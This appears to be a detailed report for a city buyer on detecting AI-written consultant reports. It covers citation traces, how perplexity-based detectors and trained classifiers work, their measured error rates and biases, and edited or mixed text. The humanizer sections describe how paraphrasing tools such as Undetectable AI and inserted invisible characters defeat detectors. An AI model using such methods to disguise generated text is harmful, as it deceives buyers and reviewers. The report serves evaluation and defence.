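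The report's citation of a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" is harder to judge. The reviewers found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, but no such speech. A model could have merged the two names, but so could a consultant misreading a conference programme. On its own, the citation would justify little more than a question to the vendor. Several unrelated fabrications would be much stronger evidence of AI use, although six footnotes to the same fake book count as only one fabrication.

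Reference managers, the programs that store and format citations, can also introduce errors. *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out that they save whatever details they receive without checking them. İlter found a magazine article credited to "Jo, A.", apparently because a database had picked up part of the illustrator's name. A consultant who did not use a model might still copy a reference that a model invented from a published paper. Searching for the same reference elsewhere can reveal the copying.

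If a subcontractor wrote the paragraph, the trace is still good evidence of model use, but it does not show that the vendor's staff used a model or knew about it. Traces confined to one chapter would be consistent with this explanation, and the chapter's drafts could confirm it or rule it out.

### When there are no traces

Finding no traces in a file is weak evidence that nobody used a model. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review by the non-profit Wiki Education, found fake sources in only 7% of articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. If generated reports were similar, finding no fake sources would lower a 50% probability of generation only to about 48%. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles cited real sources that did not contain the stated information, so Step 7 would find many more problems than a search for fake sources. But people misreport their sources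 too, which makes an unsupported claim weaker evidence of a model than a fake source.

Over time, the average generated document should contain fewer direct traces. Models that search the web can cite pages that exist, and a vendor can check every reference and delete every "oaicite" before delivery. However, the number of affected papers was still rising in early 2026, probably because more authors were using models and many were not checking the results.

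## How text detectors work and how often they err

Many reports contain no invented books or leftover chat tags, so a buyer who suspects AI use has only the wording to examine. Detectors score wording in two main ways. Likelihood methods measure how predictable a text is to a language model, while trained classifiers apply patterns learned from large collections of human and generated writing. The best commercial detectors now make very few errors on human-written English or on text generated from a plain prompt. They miss much more generated text when the model imitates a particular author, and the published tests include very little writing that resembles a consultant's report.

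### Likelihood methods

A likelihood method runs the finished text through a reference model, which need not be the model suspected of writing it. At each position, the reference model gives a probability for the token that actually comes next. Suppose four tokens in a row get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity of the phrase is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. For N tokens,

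perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 2.8 means the reference model was about as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the phrase had ended with a word whose probability was only 0.01, the perplexity would have been 6.3. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because models favour probable words. Some detectors also use burstiness, which *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) calculates from how much sentence length varies. Sentence length tends to vary less in generated text.

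Perplexity depends on the subject as well as the author. The stock phrases of public procurement are predictable no matter who writes them, so a report carefully written by a person can score as low as a generated one. Two refinements, now a few years old, are meant to correct for this.

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model replaces short spans of the text with alternatives, many times over, and the reference model scores every copy. The test statistic is

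log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

Generated text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so nearly every alteration makes it much less probable, whereas altering human text can raise or lower its probability. DetectGPT is a curvature test because it measures how sharply the probability falls away around the text. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, avoids the slow rewriting by drawing alternative words from a model's predictions.

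Binoculars, a detector from 2024, uses two closely related language models, such as a base model and the version its developer tuned to follow instructions. It calculates how improbable the actual words are, on average, under one model, and divides that by how improbable the other model's predictions are, on average, under the same model. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it affects the ratio less than it affects perplexity. A low ratio suggests generated text.

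The choice of reference model strongly affects how much generated text a detector catches. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on Kazakh text. Binoculars caught 50% of generated passages with one pair of models and 1% with another, at a false positive rate of about 1% in both cases.

Invisible characters can also make likelihood methods fail. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set several detectors to an FPR of 1% and then inserted invisible characters into the human-written documents. The FPR rose to 62% for Binoculars and 98% for a plain likelihood score, presumably because a repeated invisible character is easy to predict. Two trained classifiers still flagged almost nothing. Files converted from web pages or PDFs can contain such characters for innocent reasons, so the city should strip them from a working copy before scoring it.

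### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer collects human texts and has models write counterparts on the same topics at similar lengths. Training then adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until it gives the generated texts high scores and the human ones low scores. The developer doesn't specify which features to use. Next, the developer runs the network over a large pool of other human texts, adds the ones it wrongly flags to the training set, and trains it again. The developer can repeat this last step, called hard-negative mining, many times.

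According to Epoch AI, Pangram is a trained classifier and does not use perplexity. Its makers report that repeatedly mining for difficult training examples pushes its false positive rate towards zero. Originality.ai is also a trained classifier, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness.

A classifier can learn any difference between its human and generated training examples, including ones unrelated to authorship. Ozaman trained one on Kazakh passages in which the generated texts were usually shorter. Of the generated texts, 18.5% had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. At its default threshold, the classifier flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of human excerpts cut to 50 words. Ozaman attributes the higher rate partly to the difference in length.

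The same classifier had an AUC of 0.998, so it ranked the passages almost perfectly, but its threshold did not suit human writing outside its training data. Ozaman set a new threshold using 391 other human passages, aiming for an FPR of 1%. With so few passages, the true rate could be from 0.4% to 2.6%.

Hard-negative mining reduces errors only on the kinds of human writing in the developer's pool. Developers can easily collect news, reviews and encyclopedia articles in bulk, but not consultants' reports to city governments. Vendors rarely publish a list of what they trained on.

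### The Chicago study and its policy cap

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*: Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open classifier, based on the RoBERTa model, that OpenAI had trained on output from GPT-2, its 2019 language model. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

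The study reports results at several kinds of threshold, including one that maximizes the detection rate minus the FPR separately for each genre. At these thresholds, the FPR was at most 0.75% for Pangram, 2.4% for GPTZero and 2.2% for Originality.ai, with the highest rates on short reviews. These thresholds are of little use to a buyer because choosing them requires a labelled collection of texts in each genre. Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels.

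A policy cap on the false positive rate (FPR) is more practical. The buyer decides what FPR is tolerable, raises each detector's threshold until the share of human samples it flags falls to that level, and then compares how much generated text each detector misses. This makes the comparison fair, since a score of 0.5 can mean different things on different products. In the table, each range gives a detector's lowest and highest miss rates across the models that generated the text.

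| Detector | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | Missed at 0.5 | Missed with FPR capped at 0.5% | Missed with FPR capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have scored close to the maximum. No threshold could exclude those passages and still flag a useful number of generated ones, which is why GPTZero's figure was 100%. If the city could accept an FPR of 1%, GPTZero would have done well.

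These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. The sample is also small for measuring such low rates. A cap of 0.5% allows only ten false positives among 1,992 passages, and a count of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.9%. The sample is too small to measure the study's strictest cap, 0.01%, because even one false positive, the number Pangram produced, is a rate of 0.05%.

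GPTZero's software returns several scores for a document, and Jabarian and Imas used the average of the sentence-level probabilities. The company objected that they should have used a separate document-level class to decide whether a whole document was generated. When the company re-ran the benchmark using each product's own verdict, GPTZero and Pangram each flagged one human passage as generated, and they missed 0.7% and 1.1% of the generated passages, respectively.

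The objection is reasonable, but the re-run doesn't show how much difference the choice of score made, because GPTZero also used a newer version of its detector, from December 2025, and counted verdicts such as "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" as detections. The company says it trains on datasets from each of the benchmark's domains, though not explicitly on the benchmark itself. A buyer should record the detector's version, the threshold and the output field it relied on.

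Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Scanning a 24,000-word report would cost about $1.30 with Pangram and $3.20 with GPTZero, at the fees in the Chicago study.

### Epoch AI's test of style imitation

The generated passages in the Chicago study came from a simple request for original, human-like text on a topic. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested what happens when a model imitates a particular author. It took 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all from before 2022. For each author, it showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five of the author's passages and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then asked each model for a second piece on the same subject, using only a short prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

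This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain-prompt passages. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so the detectors could not rely on formatting. It used each detector's own verdict at its default setting.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain-prompt passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed, all genres | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
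| Imitations missed, fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Imitations missed, science | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, and it flagged one in ten of the human-written fiction passages. The other two detectors had no false positives, but by the rule of three, their true false positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%.

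A "mixed" verdict counted as a miss because a model had written every word of the generated passages. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. A buyer who only wants to know whether a model was involved might prefer the lower figures.

The results for scientific prose matter most to the city because, of the three genres, it is the closest to a consultant's report. Both are impersonal, explain methods and findings in a set order, and repeat technical terms. A model has more to get wrong when it writes a blogger's jokes or a novelist's dialogue. The resemblance is only rough, since consultants also write recommendations and sales language.

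Pangram's miss rate on scientific imitations also depended on which model wrote them. It missed 16 of 33 by Gemini, 5 of 33 by GPT-5.5 and 4 of 33 by Claude. The counts are small, but the difference between Gemini and the other two is unlikely to be due to chance.

A consultant might upload five of the firm's old reports and ask an AI model for a draft in the house style simply to reduce editing, not to evade detection. If a detector misses 25% of such drafts, a document that had a 50% chance of being AI-generated before the test would still have about a 20% chance after passing it. With the miss rates for plain prompts, that chance would be 1% or less.

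In a larger test on scientific abstracts, as in Epoch AI's test, the detector rarely flagged human text but missed a good deal of generated wording. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and on 400 AI-rewritten abstracts for each of several model versions. Pangram flagged only one human abstract. It labelled 45% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences as fully human, and 26.5% in the social sciences, its lowest miss rate in any field. The miss rate also varied strongly between model versions. The misses have a different cause from those in Epoch AI's test, because these were human abstracts that a model had reworded.

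The same products can score perfectly on easier material. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and on generated texts in the same categories, and neither detector made a mistake. A vendor could truthfully advertise that result, but it would give the city very little evidence of how accurately either detector would classify a draft in a consultant's house style.

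### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence of unfairness is Weixin Liang and colleagues' 2023 test, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell adds that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which makes their text easy for a reference model to predict (low perplexity). When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

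Schnell warns that these results may not apply to current detectors, and some later evidence is much more favourable. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero or Pangram wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who took English language tests, more often than others. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant difference only for texts under its 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley.

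The original explanation doesn't hold in every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native speakers. Ozaman summarizes the Czech study as finding no systematic bias, but also cites Stowe and colleagues (2026) among the studies showing that detectors penalize non-native writers of English. This bias has probably shrunk in the leading commercial detectors, perhaps because they rely less on perplexity, but a free detector from 2023 may still be as biased as it was then.

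#### Edited academic English

Park and colleagues drew on 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and in a professional editor's revision, to test 13 detectors. About 105,000 of the pairs came from 2018 to 2022. The four detectors based on simple word statistics flagged nearly all of these older documents, Fast-DetectGPT flagged about a quarter, and several others flagged less than 3%.

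The extreme figures are due in large part to the thresholds. Park and colleagues converted each detector's raw output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything at 0.5 or above. For the plain likelihood method, their formula reaches 0.5 at an average log probability of −5, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 148. Most fluent English is more predictable than that, so an FPR near 100% was almost inevitable. Binoculars had an FPR near 0%, but their formula for it gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, while the original method treats a low ratio as the sign of generated text. Unless the team inverted the ratio first, the low FPR is not good evidence that Binoculars rarely flags human writing.

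The comparison between the two versions of each document is more reliable, because the author and content stay the same. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's FPR from about 25% to 30%. It lowered the FPR of a classifier called MAGE from about 20% to less than 10%, and the more an editor had changed, the further MAGE's scores fell. A consultancy's copy-editor could therefore cause one detector to flag a human-written report and stop another from flagging it. The study did not test commercial detectors such as Pangram or GPTZero, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

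OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier produced very different results across these studies. It flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' older documents and 95% of the Chicago passages at a threshold of 0.5, but fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts that Chambers and Kelley tested. Genre may explain part of the gap. A label mix-up is also possible, because the program returns separate probabilities for "real" and "fake", and reading the wrong one would make a low false positive rate look high. Under either explanation, the program is unsuitable for judging a vendor.

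#### Other languages

Ozaman tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages that demonstrably predate ChatGPT. The passages came from an encyclopedia, news sites, educational sites and other web pages.

| Public detector | Human passages flagged | Generated passages caught |
|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 35.2% |
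| OpenAI RoBERTa | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0% | 0% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than generated ones, so a flag from it was weak evidence that a human wrote the passage. HC3 had a false positive rate of 0% only because it never flagged anything. When Ozaman raised the thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% on a separate Kazakh sample, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the generated text.

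TMR flagged 28 of the 33 human passages that Ozaman, a native speaker, had judged sound, so the missing text and signs of machine translation in some other passages do not explain the false positives. None of the leading commercial detectors listed Kazakh as a supported language in October 2026. A buyer should check a detector's supported languages before scoring any report that isn't in English.

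A detector that supports several languages may not work equally well in all of them. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the generated text in a non-English benchmark, about twice the rate of the downloadable version. Because it missed the other 29%, a pass is only moderate evidence that a person wrote the text.

#### Individual writers and short texts

Some autistic people report that others often mistake their writing for a model's. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9% of those from communities for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general communities. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, the detector is old, and the study grouped writers by forum membership, not diagnosis. Predictable wording doesn't seem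 to explain the difference, since the posts from the autism communities had slightly higher perplexity.

Shorter posts were also more likely to be false positives in that study, as they were for several of the Kazakh detectors. Fakespot flagged 88% of human excerpts cut to 50 words. But TMR's rate fell from 81% to 14% on the same excerpts, so shortening a text can raise or lower the false positive rate. The city should not score bullet points or captions one at a time.

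The error rate also depends on which verdicts count as flags. In Isley and colleagues' check of admissions essays from 2020 to 2022, Pangram wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of each year's essays "AI". Counting "mixed" as a flag too raised the rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%. For GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts, including "mixed" raised the range from 0.1–0.3% to 0.6–1.0%. This is a problem for the city, because a report written jointly by consultants and a model should be labelled "mixed".

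Human suspicion is a weaker signal than any of these labels. Five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.70. When an officer leaned towards AI, GPTZero had classified the essay the same way 68% of the time. If GPTZero's labels were right, an officer's suspicion would roughly double the odds that an essay was AI-written. A city hall employee's suspicion may be about as informative.

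### Business documents

None of these studies gives error rates for consultants' reports. The closest in genre are the stock analysts' reports that Li and Yu ran through an AI detector, but nobody knows which of those a model wrote. Park and colleagues' collection includes a useful sample of 6,252 business-editing jobs and 2,895 translations, but they do not report separate error rates for either.

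Templates are one likely source of error, because a detector that wrongly flags a standard passage will probably flag it in every report that reuses it. Translation is another. If consultants drafted a report in French and a program translated it into English, a detector might correctly flag the wording as machine-generated, but the flag could mislead the city about who did the analysis. The city would also have to decide whether its disclosure clause covers translation software.

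Most tests of detectors use passages written entirely by people or entirely by a model. In a real report, a model might have written the background chapter while people wrote the findings. A single score for the whole report could hide that division, so it makes sense to score chapters separately.

OpenAI's old classifier accepts only about 500 tokens, or roughly a page, and other public detectors have similar limits, so someone who pastes in a 60-page report may get a verdict on its first page alone. Testing the whole report in passages raises the chance of a false flag. A 24,000-word report, for example, takes 48 tests of 500 words each. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a human-written report of that length would have a 38% chance of at least one flag. With Pangram's false positive rate on scientific abstracts, the chance would be about 1%.

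The city could run a detector on old reports by the same consultants to measure how often it flags their human writing. To estimate the miss rate, the city could adapt Epoch AI's method by giving several current models five of those reports, asking for new chapters in the same style, and counting how many the detector passes. Using several models matters because miss rates vary so much between them. The city would need to remove confidential material from the reports first. This miss rate would apply only to unedited drafts, and consultants would normally revise a draft before delivering it.

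## Edited, rewritten and disguised text

Suppose a consultant writes a chapter of the city's report and asks a model to improve the prose, and a detector then flags the chapter. The flag is right about the wording, since the model chose many of the words, but the city would be wrong to conclude that a model did the analysis. Requests to change existing text are more common than requests for new text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change the user's own text.

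Researchers' error rates for AI-edited text depend on whether they label it as human or AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports the same flags under both labels, for human-written abstracts that a model had refined. The 64% flag rate is a detection rate if refined text counts as AI text, and a false positive rate if it counts as human text. The right label depends on what the buyer's rules allow, so more testing can't settle it.

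### Four cases under one clause

Suppose the city's next contract forbids "AI-generated" text without defining the term. If a consultant uses a model only to correct a chapter's spelling, almost nobody would call the chapter AI-generated, so a flag on it is a false positive.

Sentence polishing is much harder to classify. The findings and the order of the argument are the consultant's, but a model may have replaced half the words. The vendor will say that a person wrote the chapter, and the city can answer that a model wrote much of the wording. Both are reasonable readings of the clause, and the output of a detector can't settle which one is right.

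A consultant might instead give a model two pages of notes and get back eight pages of prose. It is correct to flag those pages as AI-generated, and the vendor has probably breached the clause, even if every finding in the notes came from the consultant's own work.

In a human rewrite of a generated draft, the model does the analysis and the consultant puts it into new words. The delivered file may contain almost no generated sentences, so the clause, read literally, might allow this, though the city would probably mind it more than polishing. Pangram defines text that a model initially generated as fully AI-generated, but its detector can examine only the final wording. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes origin as a property of the process that produced a text, not of the text itself.

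*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024), an early collection of mixed text, put polishing by a model and adaptation by a person into one broad category. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues use four classes based on who created the text and who edited it. They do this because human text that a model has polished and model text that someone has disguised often call for different responses.

### How detectors treat polished abstracts

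The 64% figure comes from a test on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract. It refined the abstract without the article, refined it with the full article for context, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The table shows the share of abstracts in each version that scored 0.5 or higher.

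| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article for context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three model versions after a humanizer | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

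The figures for 2013–15 are easier to interpret, because some researchers had probably already used a model on their recent abstracts. The study uses refinement of the abstract alone to represent editing that guidelines permit, which seems generous. The prompt told Gemini to make the writing better and more natural, and did not let it return an abstract unchanged. This is at least sentence polishing, so the results don't show how often a detector would flag text after only a spelling correction.

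To apply its clause, the city must distinguish polishing from generation. On the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 97% of the versions that Gemini wrote from the article and 64% of those that Gemini refined from the author's own abstract. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so if the city thought the two explanations equally likely before the test, a Pangram flag would raise the probability of generation to 60%. A GPTZero flag would raise it to 69%. A flag can therefore be strong evidence that a model shaped the wording but very weak evidence of whether it polished or generated the text.

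A detector can still flag polished text under a strict cap on its false positive rate. At a threshold where Pangram flagged none of the untouched older abstracts, it still flagged most of the refined ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 barely helped: on the recent abstracts, the flag rate for refined versions fell from 80.1% to 79.8%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* suggests that a strict cap would leave room for help from tools such as Grammarly, because a cautious detector would be unlikely to flag it, but that may be true only of spelling correction.

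### Estimating how much a model changed

Some newer methods estimate how much a model has edited a text, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit polished text. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for Pangram, distinguish heterogeneous text, in which a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, from homogeneous text, in which a model has reworked a person's sentences. In homogeneous text, individual words can't meaningfully be attributed to the person or the model. Their detector, EditLens, scores the whole text by how much a model has changed it.

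To train the detector, the team took human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web pages from before the release of large language models in 2022. Three models edited these texts according to 303 instructions, and also wrote complete counterparts. The team then measured how far each edited text was from its original. One measure turns both versions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes one minus their cosine similarity. Another counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original. The team then trained a language model to predict this distance from the edited text alone, since a buyer never sees the first draft.

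EditLens sorted test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the version of Pangram available at the time. The team also ran nine of Grammarly's standard commands on 197 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest EditLens scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. This suggests that a score for the degree of AI editing can help the city distinguish spelling correction from heavy rewriting.

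How well EditLens performs outside its training genres depends on the version. The largest model's average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails from the energy company Enron. A smaller EditLens model scored 0.67 on Enron emails in *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

According to Pangram, its 3 series uses the EditLens design. The abstracts study used version 3.2, so by applying a single cut-off at 0.5 it discarded information about the degree of AI use that the product was built to provide. However, the milder labels are less reliable. Pangram reports that it labels 0.14% of human essays lightly AI-assisted and 0.0064% fully AI-generated, so a false "lightly AI-assisted" label is about 22 times as common as a false "fully AI-generated" one.

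#### Finding where the edits are

A single score can hide very different kinds of editing. MixDetect, the method that Bao and colleagues propose, estimates for each word whether a model edited it and how large the edit was. For a whole text, the overall magnitude is

S = Q × M

where Q is the scope, the share of words affected, and M is the intensity, the average size of the edit among those words. If a model lightly changed 60% of a chapter's words, with an intensity of 0.2, S is 0.12. If it heavily rewrote 15% of them, with an intensity of 0.8, S is also 0.12. The first pattern suggests polishing throughout, and the other suggests that a model rewrote or added a few passages.

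The training labels come from aligning each edited text with its original. Unchanged words count as unedited. A substituted word gets an intensity between 0 and 1, depending on how much its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced, and an inserted word gets 1. Deleted words get no label, so the labels would not show edits by a model that only removed text.

MixDetect ranks a random edited word above a random unedited one 88.5% of the time. That is good enough to suggest which paragraphs to ask about, but far too weak to justify accusing anyone over a particular sentence. Its overall scores have a rank correlation above 0.9 with those of EditLens, but this is not independent confirmation because MixDetect was trained on the EditLens training texts.

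Bao and colleagues scored 86 sets of texts, each with a human draft, a human revision and a version edited by a model. The average score was 0.011 both before and after human revision, and 0.594 after model editing. The model-edited version scored highest in every set. This is encouraging for a consultancy that employs an editor, because ordinary copy-editing had shifted the scores of several older detectors. However, 86 sets are too few to establish a very low error rate.

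#### When a person rewrites generated text

Both methods are harder to interpret when a person has edited a model's draft. After expert editing, the EditLens score fell in 89% of documents, and the average change was a drop of 0.33. MixDetect's score fell in only 66% to 70% of pairs from the same collection, depending on its training. A generated text that started near 1 on EditLens would end up around 0.67. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a boundary of 0.63 between AI-edited and AI-generated text for one version of EditLens. A middling score could therefore come from a human chapter that a model polished or a generated chapter that a person reworked, and the city would want to treat those very differently.

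Text lightly rewritten by hand seems to keep some of the model's style. Kirichenko describes an experiment with 81 participants in which editing moved the text towards the writer's own style, but left it closer to the model's style than to the same person's unassisted writing. Even so, manually edited text was the hardest kind of mixed text for the detectors in *LLMTrace* (2025), which did well when a model had filled a gap in a human text or continued it.

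Detectors can also misidentify which parts of a mixed document a model wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) ran Pangram 4.1 on a published article that openly reproduced passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93% human and confidently classed some of the ChatGPT passages as human. In another trial, it classified identical sentences differently when the surrounding text changed. One article is not enough to estimate the overall error rate, but these results show that highlighting a sentence does not establish that a model wrote that particular sentence. Pangram warns that false positives are more likely in bullet lists, reference sections and templated writing.

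### What humanizers do to detection

The researchers also ran the model-written and model-refined abstracts through a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI (last row of the table above). Pangram had flagged more than 80% of them before this step. Afterwards, it flagged 1.5% of the older group and 3.4% of the recent one, and GPTZero flagged about 4% of each.

The Chicago study had tested another humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages and missed slightly more of the shorter ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones. GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, so the two studies' results differ mainly for Pangram.

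Text length could explain some of the gap. The abstracts and their rewrites averaged 180 words, compared with nearly 1,000 for the Chicago study's novel excerpts and about 800 for its résumés. But the Chicago study also included Amazon reviews of about 80 words, and Pangram's miss rate on short texts remained low.

The AI labels also cover different kinds of text. All the humanized passages in the Chicago study were written by a model from the start, whereas two-thirds of the AI-labelled abstracts were human-written ones that a model had refined. This difference can't explain the collapse either, because among the recent abstracts, Pangram's average score after humanization was only 0.03 to 0.04 for every kind of version, including those Gemini had written from the article.

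Low thresholds may have helped Pangram on the shortest Chicago texts. The study's optimized thresholds for Pangram were below 0.01 for both kinds of review. If the study also used these thresholds for the humanized texts, a score of 0.03 would have counted as a detection. The optimized thresholds for novels and résumés were close to 1, so low thresholds can't explain Pangram's success on those texts.

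The differences in tools and dates are therefore the most likely explanation. The Chicago study appeared in September 2025. The abstracts study appeared in August 2026 and used a different humanizer and a different version of Pangram. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes version 3.0 as the company's first model that could classify homogeneous mixed text, so the Chicago study evidently tested an older design. Both results can be right, because a detector may work against one humanizer and fail almost completely against another.

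A detector that withstands many known tools can still fail against the next one. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and trained a detector that generalized across them. It also withstood a model they had trained to evade it. A later product from their company, Pangram, missed nearly all the text that Undetectable AI rewrote. Pangram says that version 3.3 catches more humanized text than 3.2, and neither study tested version 4. The benchmark that *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) draws on is a more current guide. It publishes the output of 11 commercial humanizers every month, with scores from seven detectors.

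Some of these misses may result from a commercial choice. Pangram says several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly but wrongly flag more human writing, so it does not release them. Outsiders can't check this claim, but it is plausible. If it is true, disguised text still contains detectable patterns.

Detectors mostly catch people who aren't hiding their use of AI, which is a problem for buyers. On the older abstracts, Pangram was about 40 times as likely to flag an openly refined version as a disguised one. If the city acted on every flag, it would punish consultants who polish their own drafts with AI and miss nearly all of those who run generated drafts through a tool like this one.

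Disguising text can damage its content, though, and the city can look for that damage. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate passages that software had paraphrased up to five times. People gave high ratings for preserving the content in about 70% of cases for one paraphraser and 83% for another. If a paraphrase changes a condition or a quantity in a report on supplier payments, the change is a defect whoever wrote it, and staff can find it by checking the report against its sources.

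### A mathematical limit and a reply

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text, which runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no text in common. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the FPR by at most TV. This puts a ceiling on the ROC curve, and the area under that ceiling gives

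AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and at an FPR of 1% no detector can catch more than 21% of model text. With a TV of 0.9, the AUC limit rises to 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995, but the best possible detection rate at a 1% FPR is still only 91%.

Both sides accept the algebra, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that the total variation distance between human and machine text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues concede that this is very hard to test. Their evidence comes from a toy language and from four sizes of GPT-2, whose estimated distance from human text fell as the models grew. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards nearly everything a detector would use and can only make the two sources look more alike.

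Later results count against the premise for ordinary chatbot prose. The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV, which must be at least d − q if a detector has detection rate d and false positive rate q. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no errors on human passages or on AI passages written from plain prompts, so TV for those sources was probably close to 1 in 2026. It caught 75% of imitations of scientific authors with no false positives, which suggests a TV of at least about 0.75 for those. The premise is more plausible when someone tries to make a model mimic a particular writer, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues mention. The humanizer results don't settle whether the premise holds, because a 4% detection rate shows only that two detectors failed to find a difference.

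Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit for a single sample but show that detection improves with more text from the same source. If the samples are independent and the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is above zero, the distance between sets of samples from each source approaches 1 exponentially as the sets grow. The amount of text needed for detection grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

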